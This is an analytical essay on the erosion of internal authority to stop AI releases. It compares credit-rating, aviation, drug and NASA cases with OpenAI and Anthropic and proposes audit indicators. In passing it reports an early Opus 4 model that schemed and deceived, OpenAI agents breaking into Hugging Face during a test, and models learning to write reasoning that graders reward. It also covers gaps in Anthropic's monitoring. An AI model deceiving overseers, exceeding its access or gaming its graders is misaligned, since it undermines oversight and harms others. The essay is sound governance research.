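The argument about rivals is also weak because Anthropic could foresee in 2023 that competitors might not stop when it did. A promise to pause matters little unless the company will keep it when pausing requires a sacrifice. If competition is a good enough reason to drop the promise, it is hard to see what the promise was for. Anthropic's best answer is that it had expected the policy to encourage rivals and governments to follow, and that this happened less than it hoped. That is a real lesson, but Anthropic also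 dropped the promise before it had required any sacrifice, since it writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

Congresswoman Valerie Foushee offered a different explanation. In *AI Commission Co-Chair Foushee Slams Pentagon Pressure on Anthropic* (2026), she linked the change to pressure from the Defense Department, which wanted fewer limits on using Anthropic's models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The change and the pressure coincided, but there is little evidence of a link. Anthropic refused to give up those limits, and the pause commitment had little to do with them.

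### Telling learning from erosion

The rewrite reduced formal authority, whatever its motive. The published versions don't show whether effective authority also fell, though the later revisions contain some hints.

A company that revised its policy only because of what it learned would sometimes find that a rule was too weak. Anthropic has strengthened some rules since February 2026. Version 3.2, in April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, in July, required Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a public risk report. These additions concern scrutiny, however, and none of the four revisions after version 3.0 restored an unconditional rule for stopping a model.

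Version 3.4 also changed the threshold for automated research, on which both remaining delay rules depend. If AI progress would have slowed to half its old speed without AI tools, but those tools kept it at the old speed, the threshold is not crossed under the July wording, even though AI is responsible for half the progress. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend gives less cause to expect a runaway acceleration than a rising one does. This reasoning is coherent, and in practice the change means that the strictest rules take effect later.

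The same version requires Anthropic to give the full risk report to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with ordinary clearance received it. The others now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic attributes the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some material. If the company has 5,000 employees, 200 is 4% of them. The change matters because Anthropic relies on employees who have read the full report to object when the public version misleads.

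Dated drafts would show whether reviewers or a product team proposed each change, and whether a model's release depended on it. An auditor could also apply the 2025 policy to each new model and record when the policy would have required a pause. Anthropic was right to drop the old requirement if it would have stopped several models for reasons that later looked mistaken, but the revision removed a valuable check if one of the models it would have stopped went on to have its safeguards fail.

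### The officer, the board and the trust in practice

In October 2024, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replaced another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, as Responsible Scaling Officer. A co-founder is much harder to punish than one of Boeing's certification engineers, and can argue with the chief executive almost as an equal. But Kaplan helps lead the research he has to judge, and founders own large stakes in the company.

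The officer also interprets the policy and checks major contracts against it. A generous interpretation can have the same effect as an exception without anyone recording one, so waivers are difficult to count. There are some safeguards. Staff can report a breach to an executive who does not answer to the officer, complaints about the officer must go to at least one director, and the board receives a quarterly summary of reports.

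The Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of Anthropic's directors, but it cannot block an ordinary launch. It could appoint directors who would replace the chief executive, which is roughly the power OpenAI's board used in 2023. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Executives write the risk report, so they largely determine whether the board and the trust get to vote on marginal risk. If the executives conclude that the risk is low in absolute terms, they don't need to argue about marginal risk or ask for approval.

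No refusal by the officer, the board or the trust appears to be public. The best-documented delay at Anthropic came in 2022, before the policy existed, when the company held back its first Claude model, partly to avoid speeding up an AI race. The best-documented objection came from an outside evaluator, Apollo Research. In 2025 it tested an early version of Opus 4 and advised against deploying it even internally, because the model schemed and deceived people too readily. Anthropic published this advice and said it had largely fixed the problem in the version it released. Apollo's advice apparently influenced the product, but outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have delayed the launch if the fix had failed.

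### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, six weeks after ending its pause commitment, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. It did not put the model on general sale, but gave access to selected companies and other organisations that would use it to repair their systems. Anthropic was evidently still willing to restrict a model after giving up the commitment.

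But Anthropic wrote that its scaling policy had not required the restriction. The policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not hacking. A reviewer who wanted the same restriction on another model would therefore have no threshold to invoke. Anthropic may also have given up less than it seemed by restricting the model, if it lacked the computing power to serve everyone who wanted it. The case is good evidence that management restrained itself, but only weak evidence that a reviewer could force it to.

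The important unknowns are who first proposed the restriction and whether the people responsible for revenue opposed it. If records showed that the company's security testers asked for the restriction and won an argument over it, Mythos Preview would be the strongest evidence of effective authority at Anthropic.

### What METR could see

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Anthropic believes the models probably lack strong abilities to do harm covertly. It also argues that the misalignment it knows about would do little damage, and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, given its tests and its experience with earlier models. Monitoring and other controls, it argues, would probably limit much of the remaining harm. The report also covers a review that takes place before internal deployment.

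METR published its assessment of this argument on 20 October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. It suggested minor changes, which did not change METR's conclusions.

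METR's best guess was that the risk in July 2026 had indeed been low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Limited capability becomes a weaker argument for safety as models get stronger. If METR is right, Anthropic's reviewers will soon need better evidence to approve a model as low-risk. The company's willingness to wait for that evidence will be a better test of the reviewers' authority than the July decision was.

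The internal report included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. There can be good reasons to withhold such examples, since describing a gap in monitoring may help someone exploit it. But people who read only the public version would have put too much trust in monitoring, one of the main safeguards.

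In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz reviews lapses that Anthropic disclosed, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Anthropic had also often exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training, which can teach a model to write reasoning that the grader rewards.

METR's access has varied, and its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both redacted and unredacted drafts. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR (2026) then updated that review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report, which suggests the criticism had some effect.

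On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement with METR. Six METR staff received company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis, according to Akinai (2026) in Japan's Nihon Jiji Shimbun. The October review did not benefit from this arrangement because METR had agreed to the review earlier.

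Although evaluators had better access, the public did not see more of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators were free to give their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason concerns both safety and commercial advantage, and an outsider cannot easily separate the two.

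In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic itself decides when a model has crossed a threshold. If it finds that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research, its policy requires outside review when the public report is heavily redacted, and the two delay rules can apply. A reviewer therefore cannot use those rules unless Anthropic accepts that the threshold has been crossed.

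### Jacob Coxon's testimony

The best-known critic from inside Anthropic is Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026 and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he gave up his equity to leave and told her that people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". According to Euronews (2026), he wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but feel trapped because they believe less careful developers would replace them if they slowed down. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its pause commitment.

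On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council. ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) quotes him as saying the companies "move fast, break things, fix them later". He thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI.

Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, to the hearing. The other companies mostly sent policy staff. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear after the Council's speaker warned that she might subpoena them. The company representatives said in general terms that they were focused on safety, and they were open to some of the Council's proposals. Within days of Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had accepted part of Coxon's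 case by agreeing that AI development needed to slow down.

Coxon gave up his equity, which suggests that he meant what he said. But he publicly criticized the company's culture and the race between developers, and did not point to a launch that went ahead over a reviewer's objection. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards and resigned in February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, did not point to one either. He wrote of constant pressure to set aside what mattered most, but gave no example. Their accounts make undue pressure more plausible, but do not show what happened to any particular decision.

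Fortune (2026) reports that two of Coxon's former colleagues, both senior researchers still at Anthropic, publicly agreed with parts of what he had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. Both posted under their own names, which suggests they did not fear for their jobs. But talking freely about the distant future is easier than objecting to next week's launch, so their posts do not show that they could delay one.

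The pressure on such reviewers has probably grown since. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is now a public company worth about $1 trillion and has fallen out with some former allies in the safety movement. Unlike the managers at Moody's, Anthropic's employees have held equity from the start, but now that the shares are listed, they can see every day what a delay might cost.

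## What the cases share and where the comparison with AI fails

Moody's, Boeing, OpenAI and Anthropic all pay the people who are supposed to tell them when to stop. The table compares them with the FDA, which doesn't sell anything. For each, it lists the earliest possible sign of weak stop authority that can be dated from the records.

| | Moody's | Boeing 737 MAX | FDA and Vioxx | OpenAI | Anthropic |
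|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop the product | The rating committee | The FAA, partly through Boeing engineers acting for it | The Office of New Drugs, which safety staff could only advise | The chief executive, advised by the Safety Advisory Group, and now also a board committee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who paid them | Moody's, from the banks' fees | Boeing paid the engineers acting for the FAA | The government, partly from industry fees | OpenAI | Anthropic |
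| Commercial pressure | Banks could take their deals elsewhere | The Airbus A320neo and the Southwest discount | Indirect, through review deadlines tied to fees | Rival developers and investors | Rival developers and investors |
| First dated sign | A lenient lawyer's deals did worse than a strict colleague's (2002 or 2003) | Managers rejected a safety feature partly to avoid simulator training (February 2013) | 18% of responding reviewers reported pressure to approve drugs (late 2002) | Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users before the joint safety board's review (late 2022) | Anthropic narrowed a security rule eight days before a release it covered (May 2025) |
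| Time to public failure | About four and a half years | More than five and a half years | Just under two years | No failure traced to lost authority | No failure traced to lost authority |
| Who could have seen it | Managers with access to both lawyers' records | Boeing managers | The FDA, and the public from 2003 | Directors who asked for the approval records | Anyone comparing the published policies |

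The gaps of two to nearly six years depend on hindsight, so they are less encouraging than they look. Michalek, who compared the two lawyers' deals at Moody's, thought at the time that he might just have been lucky. The FDA survey did not ask about Vioxx. The signs at OpenAI and Anthropic are even more doubtful, because OpenAI's joint safety board may never have been strong and Anthropic had a reasonable argument for narrowing its rule.

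Outsiders could have seen only two of the five signs at the time. One was in a government report and the other in a policy that Anthropic chose to publish.

### Does erosion follow a set order?

It would help auditors if stop authority always eroded in the same order. In one plausible order, reviewers' workload rises first, then the burden of proof shifts onto them, managers reassign difficult reviewers, exceptions become precedents, and finally the written rules change.

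Moody's comes closest to this sequence. The first four steps happened there, and the committee's formal powers never changed. But the witnesses date few of these events, and managers may have started moving difficult lawyers well before the workload peaked.

At Boeing, the rules changed first. From 2005, the company chose the engineers who acted for the FAA, and the MAX's designers began work under that arrangement. There is no record of Boeing moving difficult engineers off the MAX before the crashes. The rules also changed first at the FDA, when Congress introduced fees and deadlines in 1992. The drug safety office already had little authority.

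OpenAI's record begins with an exception, the Indian trial of GPT-4. Testing time then shrank, the framework changed in April 2025, and the three dismissals came last. Meanwhile, the board's safety committee gained formal authority. Anthropic changed its written rules in public, but there is little public evidence about the other steps.

The steps did not follow the expected order in four of the five cases, and an auditor who waited for the early steps before worrying about the later ones would have missed most of what happened at Boeing. The burden of proof is a better guide. In every case, it fell at some point on the person who wanted to stop, such as a Boeing engineer worried about MCAS, an OpenAI tester uneasy about the GPT-4o update, or an Anthropic reviewer trying to invoke a delay rule. At the FDA, the safety staff had carried the burden all along, so it did not shift. The burden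 can also shift back to those who want to proceed, as it did when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent.

### How people get used to a flaw

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 with a flaw it had known about for years. She called the process the normalisation of deviance, in which people repeatedly accept a departure from the design until it no longer seems like one. Her book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, treats the launch as a mistake rather than misconduct.

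Hot gas had been eroding the rubber rings that sealed the shuttle's booster rockets, although the design allowed no erosion. After the first incident, engineers concluded that the joint could tolerate the damage, and each safe flight seemed to confirm this. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes the same pattern before NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, to a piece of foam that broke off the fuel tank and hit the wing. The engineers' past experience became an "elastic waistband" that stretched to fit worse and worse damage. In October 2002, the biggest foam strike so far damaged part of a booster. Managers gave it a lower status than earlier strikes and twice postponed the deadline for dealing with it, the second time until after Columbia's last flight.

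The evidence was confusing at the time because, as Vaughan explains in *System Effects*, a flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Nobody hid the problem. Senior officials knew about it, but they were uninformed bosses in Aghion and Tirole's sense because they relied on the project teams' analysis. Each higher review therefore tended to confirm the one below.

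For years there was no override to record, because the engineers themselves had judged the flaw acceptable. The loss of authority became visible only when some of them changed their minds. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer recommended a delay because of the cold. Managers asked them to prove that flying was unsafe, when normally engineers had to prove that it was safe. The engineers didn't have the data to prove it, partly because NASA had never considered the question urgent enough to test. The company's managers then voted without the engineers and withdrew the recommendation.

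*Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that Vaughan largely wrote the chapter in which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board agrees with her, so the board's agreement is not independent support for her theory. But NASA's own documents record the downgraded classifications and postponed deadlines.

NASA also stopped launches, sometimes for months, when it found an obvious threat such as a cracked fuel duct. Similarly, Boeing suspended MAX flights over suspect engine parts but not over doubts about MCAS.

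Vaughan's theory explains how sincere people come to accept a flaw. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered a reason why organisations tend to move towards danger. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he pictures staff working inside a space with three boundaries. The company fails financially beyond the first, the workload becomes unbearable beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. Managers push away from the first boundary and tired staff push away from the second, so as people experiment with ways to make their jobs easier, their work drifts towards the third. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a simulation that reproduces this drift. The simulation shows that his account is coherent, but not how often real companies behave this way.

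Rasmussen also explained why multiple safeguards can decay unnoticed. Suppose a company has three independent checks, each of which misses one dangerous flaw in ten. Together they miss one in a thousand. If one check stops working, the other two miss one in a hundred. But if 20 products each have one dangerous flaw, there is still an 82% chance that the two remaining checks catch them all, so the company will probably see no difference.

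His preferred remedy was to show people where the safe boundary lies and let them practise working near it. He thought safety campaigns helped only as long as managers kept them up.

### Cases chosen because they failed

Investigators examined Moody's, Boeing and the FDA's handling of Vioxx because something had gone badly wrong, and they found the warnings they were looking for. Aircraft programmes that have never had an accident don't have their emails examined for 18 months, so it is hard to know how many of them also had overworked reviewers and managers who disliked bad news, though probably many did.

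Suppose that 5% of companies suffer a major failure over some period, and that 90% of those show the warning signs first. If 50% of the companies that avoid failure also show the signs, a company with the signs has about a 9% chance of failing. If 10% of them do, the chance is about 32%. The case histories help to estimate how often failing companies show the signs, but they give almost no information about how often other companies do, and the chance of failure depends heavily on that second rate.

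OpenAI and Anthropic are in the comparison for other reasons, mainly because they are important and much is known about them. That creates a different bias, because a developer that publishes little and has few leaks would show fewer signs.

### Banks with stronger and weaker risk officers

A better test would compare many organisations whose internal controls differ, including those where nothing went wrong. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) did this for 72 large American banking companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007.

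Ellul and Yerramilli built an index of how much standing each bank gave to risk management. Four of its six parts concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had financial experience, and whether the committee met more often than average. A statistical procedure set the weight of each part. The outcome they measured was tail risk, which they defined as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7%.

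Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits during the financial crisis. An index one standard deviation higher (roughly a typical difference between banks) was associated with 11% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself in other years from 1995 to 2010. A rise of one standard deviation was associated with 13% lower tail risk the following year, a useful but modest improvement that would reduce the average loss on a bad day from 4.7% to about 4.1%.

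A cautious bank might both take fewer risks and pay its risk officer well, without the officer restraining anybody. Comparing a bank with itself over time removes the effect of a culture that never changes, but a bank could become more cautious after a bad year, then cut its risks and raise the officer's pay at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that this could not explain the whole result, though they admit that the officer's influence is very hard to separate from the bank's own caution. A link between the index and holdings of risky mortgage securities also disappeared once they allowed for the unusually large holdings of the biggest banks. The index measures an officer's status, which is only a proxy for the ability to refuse a trade.

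*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) studied the effects of the Dodd-Frank Act, which required a board risk committee at listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets and a chief risk officer at those with at least $50 billion. The study compared banks that had to add a committee or officer with banks that already had one, and banks just above each threshold with banks just below. Neither the committee nor the officer reduced risk, and there was weak evidence that appointing a risk officer increased it.

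These results can both be right. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how senior and well paid the risk officer was, whereas Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured whether the role existed. A bank can comply with the law by appointing a risk officer without giving that person any effective authority. The newer study is better designed to identify causes, but its findings apply mainly to banks near the two thresholds, and other parts of the same law may have hidden a small effect.

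Neither study observed reviewers rejecting anything. *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) did, using about 76,000 mortgage applications to a large European bank. The bank paid loan officers according to how much they lent and paid risk managers a fixed salary. A loan officer could approve a safe-looking application alone, but a risk manager had the final decision on riskier ones. The bank used a strict cutoff to separate the two kinds of application and moved it in May 2009, so Berg could compare similar loans with and without a review. Reviews cut defaults by more than half. The result held when he checked whether loan officers had altered the figures to avoid a review.

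The risk managers approved about 80% of the loans they saw. If refusals alone halved the default rate, the 20% they refused must have included about 60% of the loans that would have defaulted. That is possible, but the prospect of a review may also have made loan officers more careful. In slides for a talk in Chicago, Berg compares risk managers to the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who argued against proposed saints. The Church rarely rejected a candidate, and he thinks the advocate's presence was enough to keep the proposals honest. The lower default rate is evidence that a reviewer who usually says yes can still have considerable effective authority.

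### A refusal that held

In November 2008 a valve that controlled the flow of hydrogen broke during a flight of the space shuttle Endeavour. NASA worried that the same kind of valve could break on Discovery, the next shuttle to fly, and damage its fuel system. It postponed the launch several times for tests, then held a formal review on 20 February 2009 to decide whether to fly a week later.

According to *STS-119* (2009), an article on the news site NASASpaceflight, the shuttle programme's managers recommended in a presentation that NASA "accept the risks as discussed" and launch with the valves already installed. Several participants came intending to dissent because they considered the test data either negative or inconclusive. Harwood's *Shuttle launch put on hold* (2009) reported that night that there was still no consensus after 13 hours and that senior management had declined to set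 a launch date. *Space Shuttle Launch in Limbo Over Suspect Fuel Valves* quotes the programme manager, John Shannon, as saying that there was "just a sense of unease" about the rigour of the analysis.

The Challenger engineers also had only unease. In 2009 unease was enough to hold the launch, because the people who wanted to fly had to resolve it first. They did more work on the valves, and by 9 March officials were confident that cracks were unlikely and cleared the launch (*Space Shuttle Discovery Poised for Liftoff on Wednesday*, Satellite Today, 2009). *Getting to Yes* (2013), published in NASA's own ASK Magazine, calls the mission an exception to the normal unanimous "go" decision.

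The case has limits. NASA had lost two crews, and by then expected dissent at these meetings. Its managers faced a tight schedule but had no customers who might go elsewhere. Nobody knows whether a launch on 27 February would have ended badly, so the refusal may not have prevented an accident. The case still shows that reviewers can delay a launch that the responsible managers want without proving it is dangerous, and that better evidence can resolve the dispute and allow the flight within a few weeks.

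### What is different about AI

Berg studied tens of thousands of loans, and Moody's CDO group rated more than 600 deals in 2006, but an AI developer makes only a few major release decisions a year. If reviewers normally object to one launch in six, there is a 33% chance that they will not object to any of the next six, even if nothing has changed. The chance of no objections in 60 launches would be less than one in 50,000. Methods that would quickly detect that a loan reviewer had been silenced could therefore take a decade to detect the same thing for a reviewer at an AI developer, and by then the models would have changed completely.

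It is also harder to tell whether a decision was right in AI than in lending, where a borrower repays or defaults, usually within a few years. If a developer releases a model and no catastrophe follows, the reviewers may have judged correctly, or the model may have been too weak to do much harm, as METR thought of Anthropic's July models. This uncertainty also makes Rasmussen's remedy difficult to apply, because nobody knows exactly where the safe boundary is.

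AI developers write most of the rules that their reviewers apply. Boeing could argue that MCAS complied with the regulations, but it could not rewrite them a week before certification. Moody's is a closer parallel because it wrote its own rating methods and loosened some of them during the boom. The difference from Boeing may shrink, since California and Europe now regulate safety frameworks and OpenAI has enforceable agreements with two attorneys general.

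The aircraft and drug comparisons are weakest on timing. A new 737 cannot kill passengers before an airline flies it, so a veto over certification comes early enough. An AI model can cause harm while only its developer is using it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a committee that could only block releases could not have stopped them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, warned that the most advanced systems might never be used outside the companies that built them, and wrote that governance of this internal use "appears absent". They found better parallels in research on dangerous germs, new chemicals and pesticides, where some controls apply before a product reaches anyone outside. Developers have since extended some reviews to internal use, but a reviewer whose authority begins at release may still be too late to prevent harm.

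AI researchers can also find another job far more easily than most of the analysts and engineers in the older cases, which should make them harder to intimidate. When nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023, they had more power than the board. But they used it to reverse the board's decision, and hundreds of people are unlikely to resign in support of one reviewer's objection. A frustrated reviewer can also leave instead of arguing. The developer then loses the objection and may replace the reviewer with someone more agreeable.

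### Was there ever anything to erode?

Some critics think that a weakening internal veto is not a warning sign, because the veto never constrained anyone. They argue that frontier AI needs enormous investment, and that investors will not keep funding a company that might refuse to sell its product. A developer can therefore keep a veto only until it becomes expensive.

An internal committee probably could not shut down a leading developer for a year. OpenAI's directors gave in to employees and an investor within five days of firing Sam Altman, and Anthropic dropped its pause commitment before it ever had to keep it.

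But stop authority does not have to be that strong to matter. Berg's bank was out to make money, and it gave its risk managers a real veto because bad loans cost it money. Ellul and Yerramilli tested a version of the critics' view, that banks appoint powerless risk officers to please regulators, and their results count against it for banks where the officer had high standing. Moody's was also a business in 1999, and its analysts could then refuse to rate a deal without much concern for what a competitor had done, though they later lost that freedom.

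The objection is much stronger when the harm from a mistake falls on other people. A bank loses money when it makes a bad loan, whereas investors suffered most of the losses on the securities that Moody's rated. AI developers face both situations. Commercial managers had their own reasons to want GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled. But a model that makes it slightly easier to build a biological weapon may not lose the company any customers, so a reviewer who wants to hold it back has to rely much more on authority.

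## Indicators that could be tracked, and how to read them

A board can observe effective authority only indirectly, by examining what happens to objections, how long reviews take, how the company treats people who object, and how its rules change. The table defines thirteen such indicators. In the table, a "review" is any recorded assessment of whether the company may train a model further, use it internally or release it. Counting only public releases would leave out incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

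The indicators come from the cases in earlier sections, and nobody has shown that they predict failures at AI developers. An unusual value is a reason to investigate.

| Group | Indicator | Formula or exact question | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Stop rate | Reviews ending in delay, restriction or refusal ÷ all completed reviews | Review decisions |
| Decisions | Override rate | Objections that a senior person overruled ÷ all recorded objections | Draft and final reviews, decision memos |
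| Decisions | Waivers and renewals | Waivers ÷ reviews, and renewed waivers ÷ waivers that reached their expiry date | A waiver register with expiry dates |
| Process | Review effort | Working days per review, and reviewer-days per release | Access logs, staffing records |
| Process | Early launch dates | Releases with a fixed date before the review ended ÷ all releases | Calendars, contracts, invitations |
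| Process | Burden of proof | "If the evidence had been inconclusive, would this release have gone ahead?" | Separate interviews with the reviewer and the product lead |
| People | Moves after objecting | Share of objectors reassigned or dismissed within 12 months, minus the share among similar colleagues | Personnel files, objection records |
| People | Relative departures | Reviewers' yearly departure rate ÷ the company average | Personnel files |
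| People | Pay and promotion | Objectors' average pay rise and promotion rate, minus those of similar colleagues | Payroll and share awards |
| People | Undue pressure | "In the past 12 months, has anyone pressed you to change or withhold a safety conclusion for reasons other than the evidence?" | An anonymous survey run by outsiders |
| Rules | Loosening before a release | Changes that loosened a rule for a release due within 14 days ÷ all rule changes | Dated drafts, release calendar |
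| Rules | Reporting lines | "Who decides your pay, and is that person also responsible for the launch date?" | Interviews, organisation chart |
| Rules | Classification gap | Models placed in a lower risk class than their test results implied ÷ all classified models | Test results, final classifications |

### Decisions

A low stop rate can mean that reviewers have given up, as some analysts at Moody's did, or that product teams now fix problems before submitting a model. A developer could inflate the rate by sending reviewers unfinished models and recording each predictable request for more work as a delay. It could also count delays that had nothing to do with safety, like OpenAI's first postponement of its open-weight model. The record of each stop should give the reason, how long the stop lasted, and what changed before the model went ahead.

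The override rate means little without the number of objections. If managers overrule 3 out of 30 objections, reviewers are evidently still objecting. If a company's record shows no overrides and no objections, much like Boeing's would have on MCAS, it may be that nobody bothers to object. Managers can also have good grounds for an override, as the FDA probably did when it kept the arthritis drug Arava on the market. Managers can hide overrides most easily by persuading reviewers to withdraw an objection, or reword it as a comment, before anyone records it. An auditor can compare the first drafts of reviews with the final versions and count the objections that disappeared without new evidence.

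Waivers are often sensible, for example when a new requirement proves impractical or a safeguard arrives a week late. Renewing a waiver is more worrying because the problem has outlasted the temporary reason for granting it. At Moody's, banks turned one-off concessions into precedents by asking for the same terms on the next deal. A developer can keep its waiver count low by interpreting a requirement loosely or rewriting it. It can also go ahead without asking for a waiver, as Microsoft did when it tested GPT-4 in India, so a launch before the review is complete should count as a waiver.

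### Process

Review effort corresponds to the number of deals per lawyer at Moody's. A fall in reviewer-days may only mean that automated tests now do the routine work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how much oversight AI research needs from how much people achieve. Automation can increase both, since AI tools give researchers more time for checking but also produce more code and experiments to check. Falling effort is therefore a worse sign when there is more work to check than before.

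A company could make its reviews look longer by starting the clock while the model is still changing, or by listing everyone who received a summary as a reviewer. It is safer to count only the days on which named reviewers had access to the version the company released. The auditor should also check whether reviewers received the computing power they requested, since OpenAI's Superalignment team complained that it had not.

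Launch dates set before the test results are in matter because of cases like GPT-4o, when OpenAI reportedly sent out launch party invitations before it had the results. Large launches need planning, and a company that sets a date early may still be willing to move it, so the auditor should also check how often a date moved after reviewers found a problem. Managers can hide an early date by calling it a target or never writing it down, but customer contracts and venue bookings are harder to disguise.

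The burden of proof is the least numerical of these indicators and probably the most useful, since in every earlier case it fell at some point on the person who wanted to stop. Asking the reviewer and the product lead separately who bears it makes it harder for them to agree on a convenient answer. A company could also state in every decision memo that the product team had proved its case, so an auditor can take the last five disputes in which the tests were inconclusive and count how many of the releases went ahead. For a minor update to a well-understood model, it can be reasonable to go ahead unless someone finds a problem.

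### People

Michalek kept his job at Moody's after the banks complained, but his managers stopped assigning him to some of their deals. An indicator that counted only dismissals would have missed him. Companies also reassign people for ordinary reasons, and some reviewers who object do break rules, as OpenAI says of the three researchers it dismissed. Comparing objectors with similar colleagues helps to distinguish these cases from retaliation. A manager could still evade that comparison by waiting thirteen months, offering the reviewer a grander title with no access to releases, or negotiating a resignation. Auditors should therefore ask what work each objector does now.

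Departures are weaker evidence. Suppose a company loses 12% of its staff in a year, and 6 of its 25 reviewers leave. The reviewers' departure rate is twice the company's, but there is about a 7% chance of at least six departures even if reviewers are no more likely to leave than anyone else. Rivals may also be offering safety researchers more money. Departures are stronger evidence when people give reasons that an auditor can check, as Leike did at OpenAI. A company can lower the reviewers' departure rate by moving unhappy reviewers to another department before they resign, so the calculation should use the list of reviewers from the start of the year.

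Comparing the pay of people who raised objections with that of their colleagues can reveal quieter retaliation, which the FAA's expert panel thought was still possible at Boeing. Differences in seniority or performance may explain a gap, though performance ratings are a poor control if the manager suspected of retaliating wrote them. A company might also reward people who raised trivial objections and penalise the few whose objections delayed a release, which would leave the average unchanged. The comparison should therefore separate objections that delayed a release from those that didn't, and include shares as well as salary.

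The survey question covers twelve months so that a board can compare one year with another, which the wording of the FDA surveys did not allow. The results should also include the number of reviewers who did not answer. As with complaints of interference at Boeing, a rise in the figure may mean only that staff trust the process more. Managers can lower the figure by changing the wording, or by making a small team doubt that its answers are anonymous.

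### Rules

Anthropic narrowed a security requirement eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. Such timing may be innocent, because people discover a rule's defects when they first have to apply it. It may also be coincidence. If a company releases a model every six weeks, a third of all days fall within the two weeks before a release. If it changes rules eight times at random, two or three of the changes will fall in those periods on average, and there is about a 9% chance that five or more will. The indicator therefore counts only changes that loosen a rule for the coming release.

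A company can avoid a suspicious date by loosening the rule a month earlier, or by leaving the public policy alone and changing the internal instructions for running a test. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires companies that sign it to record how and why they changed their safety framework, with a version number and date. These records make published changes easier to follow, but an auditor also needs to see the internal instructions.

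Interviews with Boeing's certification engineers showed that an organisation chart is poor evidence of reporting lines. One way to comply with the European code is to assign risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer helps lead its research and so would not qualify, although another executive could fill the role. At a small company, the only person who understands the risk may also be running the research. A larger company could meet the condition by appointing an independent executive whom nobody consults, so interviewers should also ask who last discussed a disputed result with the reviewer.

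The classification gap indicator is based on credit rating agencies. In the working-paper version of *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2009) found that 84% of one agency's adjustments to its model's output enlarged the AAA share. If the adjustments had only corrected an imprecise model, we would expect more of them to have reduced that share.

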